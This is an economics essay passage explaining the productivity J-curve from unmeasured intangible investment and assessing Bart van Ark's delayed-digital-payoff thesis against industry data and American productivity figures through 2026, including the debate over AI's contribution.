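A hypothetical firm has 100 workers and no machines, and each worker makes one unit of goods a year. If ten of them spend a year redesigning how the firm works, the other 90 make 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. But if the redesign is worth the ten units those workers would have made, the firm has produced 90 units of goods and an asset worth 10, so its true productivity has not changed.

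The next year all 100 workers return to making goods, and the redesign raises their annual output by 2 units, to 102. Statisticians who count only the workers as an input conclude that TFP has risen by 2 per cent. But the extra 2 units are the return on an asset that the firm has already paid for. If statisticians also counted the asset's services as an input worth 2, they would find TFP unchanged.

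| | Goods made | Measured TFP | True TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the redesign | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| During the redesign | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| After the redesign | 102 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

Measured TFP is too low at first because some output is not counted, and too high later because some input is not counted. Plotted over time, it dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. The early error also lowers measured labour productivity. The later one affects only TFP, since each worker really does produce more after the redesign.

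In an economy where some firms are always reorganising, both errors occur together. Missing output is the larger error while intangible investment is growing quickly, but missing input overtakes it once that investment slows and firms are using what they have built. Syverson says in his essay for the Economic Innovation Group that with other technologies, the period of understatement could last well over a decade and the total error could reach double-digit percentages. An error that built up to 10 per cent over twelve years would lower measured growth by about 0.8 points a year, which is large compared with an American slowdown of 1.1 points.

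On this account, part of van Ark's delay is a measurement error. The staff time that firms spent on digital transformation appeared in the statistics as a cost without a return, but some of it was unrecorded investment. His finding that knowledge-based assets were still growing fits this pattern. But the explanation works only if unrecorded investment grew faster relative to output after the slowdown began than before it, and the evidence for that is weak. When Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf included research, training and organisational capital in their corrections, the slowdown in labour productivity did not shrink.

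The J-curve also makes slow growth harder to interpret. Syverson warns that artificial intelligence (AI) could be having an effect even if measured growth stayed slow, and the same reasoning applies to mobile and cloud technology in 2016. To tell a hidden gain from a disappointing technology, economists need to know whether firms have built something valuable or merely spent the money. If the ten workers' redesign fails, the firm has no new asset, and the 10 per cent fall in productivity is a real loss. Some of the costs van Ark and his colleagues describe, such as paying for old and new systems at once, may be losses of this kind.

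## How the argument has fared since 2016

Van Ark's theory predicted that productivity growth would recover first in industries that use digital technology heavily and then elsewhere. He, Klaas de Vries and Abdul Erumban looked for this recovery in industry data in 2019, 2021 and 2024, and found mixed results. American productivity growth has since picked up, but economists disagree about how much artificial intelligence (AI) has contributed.

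### The search for a tipping point

In their 2019 paper for the European Commission, van Ark and colleagues suggested that Europe and the United States might be at a "tipping point", after which the effects of digital technology would spread more widely. European productivity growth had improved slightly from 2016 to early 2018, and they wanted to know whether the improvement was more than cyclical.

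They also changed how they grouped industries, using an OECD ranking based on robots, ICT specialists and online sales as well as ICT spending. As before, they kept digital-producing industries separate and divided the rest into heavier and lighter users.

| Contribution to growth of output per hour, percentage points a year | US 2003–07 | US 2013–17 | EU 2003–07 | EU 2013–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
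| Digital producers | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Heavier users | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Lighter users | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| All industries (per cent) | 1.71 | 0.57 | 1.17 | 0.87 |

Between 2013 and 2017, digital producers made up about 8 per cent of the American economy but contributed 0.49 percentage points of its 0.57 per cent annual growth, while heavier users of digital technology contributed 0.11 points. In the European Union, the heavier users contributed 0.45 points, about half of all growth.

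Productivity growth was also becoming more widespread across industries in Europe and less so in the United States. Industries with rising productivity accounted for 73 per cent of the EU economy in 2013–17, up from 55 per cent ten years earlier. In the United States, their share fell from 78 to 45 per cent.

This fits poorly with van Ark's argument. The contribution of American users had almost disappeared, even though American firms had been quicker to adopt big-data analytics and so should have reached the deployment phase first.

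The European evidence is also weaker than it first looks. The heavier users' contribution had fallen by more than a third from its 2003–07 level, by van Ark and colleagues' own figures, although they describe it as only slightly lower. It was higher than the average for 2007–17, but that period includes the financial crisis, so much of the improvement may have been ordinary recovery. Growth in EU output per hour then slowed from 1.3 per cent in 2017 to 0.7 per cent in 2018, and in Germany it stopped. Van Ark and colleagues called the evidence for a structural improvement "still thin".

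### Recalculating the heavy users' share

The 2019 paper also makes it possible to recalculate the most striking result of 2016, the heavy users' share of the slowdown. For the United States, comparing 1996–2006 with 2007–2017,

$$\frac{1.14 - 0.25}{2.06 - 0.96} = \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 81\%$$

The ratio is the fall in the heavier users' contribution divided by the fall in total growth. The table shows the same ratio for the other two countries.

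| Share of the slowdown, per cent | Heavier users, 2016 figures | Heavier users, 2019 figures | Digital producers, 2019 figures | Lighter users, 2019 figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 81 | 4 | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 54 | 40 | 17 | 43 |
| Germany | 66 | 27 | 16 | 56 |

Germany goes from the highest share to the lowest, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the later ones cover more years and use newer data. Chemicals, oil refining, utilities and transport services also moved from the group of heavier users to the group of lighter users, while some smaller manufacturing and service industries moved the other way. Van Ark and colleagues thought the regrouping generally raised the heavier users' contribution a little, so it doesn't obviously explain the German reversal. It may still matter there, since Germany has an unusually large chemical industry.

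Even the American figure depends heavily on the choice of years. Comparing 2003–07 with 2013–17, which leaves out the crisis, reduces the heavier users' share of the slowdown from 81 to 43 per cent. They had supplied 35 per cent of growth in 2003–07, so they still slowed more than other industries, but by much less. The British share rises to almost 150 per cent, because the lighter users improved while the heavier ones slowed.

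### From the pandemic to the 2024 test

Van Ark, de Vries and Erumban (2021), in *How not to miss a productivity revival once again*, still saw time lags as the main reason for slow growth. They speculated that, as economies recovered from the COVID-19 recession, digital transformation had more potential to bring significant medium-term gains than in the previous fifteen years. This is more specific than anything in the 2016 forecast, though a claim about potential is compatible with a wide range of outcomes.

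In *Are Intangibles Running out of Steam?*, van Ark, de Vries and Erumban (2024) wrote that the New Digital Economy "might still be" in its installation phase. They dated the start of the latest round of technology to the early 2010s, rather than about 2007 as previously, and added AI and robotics to it. These changes make a long delay in productivity gains easier to accept, but they also make the forecast of those gains harder to test.

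The 2024 paper tested the delay explanation by using investment in intangible assets to separate likely early adopters from likely late ones. It classed industries as intangible-intensive if they invested more than 12.7 per cent of their value added in these assets. If the slowdown were simply due to delayed adoption, most of it would be in the other industries.

| Contribution to growth of output per hour, percentage points a year | 1996–2007 | 2011–2019 |
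|---|---|---|
| United States, intangible-intensive | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| United States, other industries | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| United Kingdom, intangible-intensive | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| United Kingdom, other industries | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Nine EU countries, intangible-intensive | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Nine EU countries, other industries | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The intangible-intensive industries slowed more in absolute terms in all three places. Van Ark and colleagues concluded that the slowdown was "not just a matter of lagging industries" and that the leading industries had problems too. They suggested that the new technologies might require so much upfront investment that only large firms could afford them, which would slow the technologies' spread.

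However, the intangible-intensive industries also started from a larger contribution. In the United States their contribution halved, while that of the other industries fell by more than two thirds. In Britain the contributions of both groups fell by roughly 70 per cent. The intangible-intensive industries did slow, but the table shows them slowing disproportionately only in the EU, where the numbers are small. Part of the difference from the earlier results may come from retail and wholesale trade, which uses a lot of digital technology but invests relatively little in intangibles.

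The paper also gives some evidence on the productivity J-curve, the idea that statistics miss part of what firms produce while they reorganise. Van Ark and colleagues counted training, branding, organisational improvements and other investments that official output figures leave out. Including these reduced the measured slowdown from 2.0 to 1.7 percentage points in the United States, from 2.3 to 2.0 in Britain and from 0.6 to 0.5 in the EU. Unrecorded investment seems to explain only about a seventh of the slowdown.

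American firms were still building these assets. Their real investment in the unrecorded kinds grew by 5.0 per cent a year in 2011–19, up from 3.1 per cent before the crisis. Growth in computer hardware and other physical capital per hour worked had slowed much more, and this accounted for about a third of the American productivity slowdown.

Van Ark and colleagues then examined whether industries that added intangible capital also had faster TFP growth. If the new assets were raising productivity in ways that growth accounting doesn't attribute to capital, the two should rise together. The results were weak and mixed. In the United States after the crisis, TFP growth was lower where firms had added more organisational and similar assets, although combining these assets with ICT equipment had a small positive effect. They called the analysis preliminary, and it can't establish causes, but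 it gives little sign that the reorganisation had begun to raise productivity by 2019.

Others saw more encouraging signs. An article by Filippo Bontadini and colleagues in the same journal issue had "A Resumption of TFP Growth" in its title. The Productivity Institute's summary of the issue describes recent figures as consistent with wider use of cloud computing, big data and AI, but adds that knowledge now spreads less easily between firms than it used to.

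### The American revival

The industry data in the 2024 paper end just before American productivity growth improved. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 2.1 per cent a year between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.5 per cent a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. As a result, output per hour is about 4 per cent higher than it would have been at the earlier rate.

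Syverson's August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group gives almost the same comparison, with growth of about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022. He starts there to avoid the pandemic swing, when productivity jumped and then fell back, probably mostly because the mix of people at work had changed. The two starting dates give similar results, so the improvement doesn't depend on which one is used.

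The choice of baseline matters more. The revival looks much larger when measured against the 0.8 per cent a year of 2010–18. But 2.1 per cent only matches the American average since 1947, and is well below the nearly 3 per cent a year that Syverson gives for 1995–2004.

Growth has continued at about this rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate of 3.6 per cent for that quarter alone, but quarterly figures vary too much to show a trend. The annualised rate was only 0.8 per cent in the first quarter, revised up from 0.3.

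Europe does not seem to have had a comparable revival. According to van Ark and colleagues' 2024 figures, growth in the market economy, which excludes most public services, averaged 0.7 per cent a year in Britain and 1.1 per cent in nine EU countries, including Germany, between 2011 and 2019. Productivity growth in advanced countries has generally remained weak since 2019, with the United States the main exception. As with the earlier American boom, access to the technology can't explain the difference, since British and German firms can buy much the same cloud services and AI models.

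Van Ark's expectation of 2021 has held up fairly well in the United States and poorly in Europe. It is harder to say whether digital technology caused the American improvement.

### The dispute over artificial intelligence

Brynjolfsson thinks AI is already raising productivity. In February, Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that Brynjolfsson believed the United States was moving into a "harvest phase", the part of the J-curve in which earlier investments begin to produce returns. Fat Tail Daily (2026), an investment newsletter, puts the Stanford estimate of American productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 per cent, nearly double the average of the previous decade.

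The official figure for productivity growth in 2025 is now 2.1 per cent. For all American business, including farming, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that growth slowed from 3.0 per cent in 2024 to 2.2 per cent in 2025. Growth is still faster than in the 2010s, but these figures show little sign that a payoff from digital technology began in 2025.

Brynjolfsson is ahead in his bet with Gordon, who expects growth to stay slow. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in American business outside farming averages more than 1.8 per cent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Growth averaged 2.1 per cent a year up to mid-2026, so an average of about 1.2 per cent for the rest of the decade would be enough. But the bet doesn't depend on why productivity grows, so Brynjolfsson could win even if AI had contributed very little.

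Syverson doubts that AI started the acceleration, because investment in AI was still small relative to the economy when growth picked up in 2022. The increase in Americans changing jobs and starting businesses during the pandemic fits the timing better. By 2025, spending on AI infrastructure was large enough to be obvious in national investment figures, and he thinks AI may be contributing now.

By early 2026, most executives had not noticed any contribution from AI to productivity. Researchers from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University surveyed nearly 6,000 executives (AI News, 2026). According to Inklaar's (2026) summary of the results for the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, nearly 70 per cent of firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.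 The firms still expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.4 per cent in the coming years, which would add a little under half a percentage point to annual growth if spread over three years.

Executives may not notice a gain of one or two per cent, particularly if staff use the time they save for other work. The survey also covers years when many firms had only begun to experiment with AI. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with AI having already caused a large acceleration in national productivity growth. A few very productive firms could in principle have caused that acceleration on their own, but this would be closer to van Ark's description of installation than to widespread gains.

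Syverson also compared the change in each sector's contribution to American productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the share of its firms using AI in 2025, weighted by employment. Sectors that used more AI had improved more on average, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. Retail was the main exception, with a large improvement despite fairly low use of AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles, though Syverson warns against dropping a sector because it doesn't fit the pattern.

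Retail may be the most interesting case for van Ark's argument. He had classified trade as a heavy user of digital technology long before generative AI, and retailers were ahead of manufacturers in the big-data survey he used in 2016. If older digital technology were finally raising productivity, one would expect a large improvement in a sector like retail, which uses a lot of it but not much AI. The pandemic also moved much shopping online, which could have forced retailers to complete changes they had put off. But retail is only one sector, and its productivity could have risen for other reasons.

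The two explanations are harder to tell apart in the other sectors. The heaviest users of AI are information, finance and professional services, which were also among the main producers and users of earlier digital technology. If their productivity improves, the cause could be AI, the cloud software they bought ten years ago, or both. Syverson's comparison also begins in 2019, so it includes several years in which few firms used generative AI.

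Van Ark has been cautious about AI. In 2024 he and his colleagues wrote that new digital technologies such as AI had not done much for productivity growth "at least through 2019". They cited research showing that only 6 per cent of American firms used AI-related technology in 2018, and census figures suggesting that the share had barely changed by late 2023. They took this as support for the time-lag explanation. His later work on AI includes a 2025 paper with Joel Hoskins on its responsible use in adult social care, listed in The Productivity Institute's *Bart van Ark* (2025). In its commentary on American productivity in the third quarter of 2025, which does not carry his name, the institute described AI adoption as limited but rising, especially in large firms.

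### Deployment or a new installation

Van Ark's 2016 claim fares differently depending on whether AI completes the digital revolution or begins another one.

Van Ark and Perez have good reasons to treat AI as part of the ICT era. Firms usually reach AI models through the cloud, and the models are most useful to firms that already keep their records in digital form. On this view, the investments of the 2010s prepared firms for AI, which could finally turn those investments into productivity gains. Van Ark would have been right that the gains were delayed, but his explanation would have been wrong, or at least incomplete. In 2016 he expected firms to benefit once they had learned to use mobile technology, data and the cloud. If they needed an invention that was not yet available, better management and faster adoption could not have brought the gains much sooner.

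Syverson calls AI "plausibly the newest general purpose technology", which would make it the start of a new cycle. Current spending resembles the installation phase, with investors paying for infrastructure well before returns are proven and most firms still looking for uses. If AI does start a new cycle, mobile and cloud technology should have had their own deployment phase, and the obvious candidate is the acceleration in American productivity growth that began in 2022, before AI investment became large. An extra 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points a year would be respectable, though modest compared with the 1995–2004 boom, and most of Europe has missed it.

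A new installation phase would also make the figures harder to interpret. Firms reorganising around AI have new costs and unrecorded investments, which could hide gains from the older technology just as they arrive. Weak growth in the late 2020s could mean either that the 2016 forecast had failed or that the next delay had begun. Van Ark and his colleagues added AI to the New Digital Economy in 2024 without choosing between these possibilities, so their version of the argument could hold in either case.
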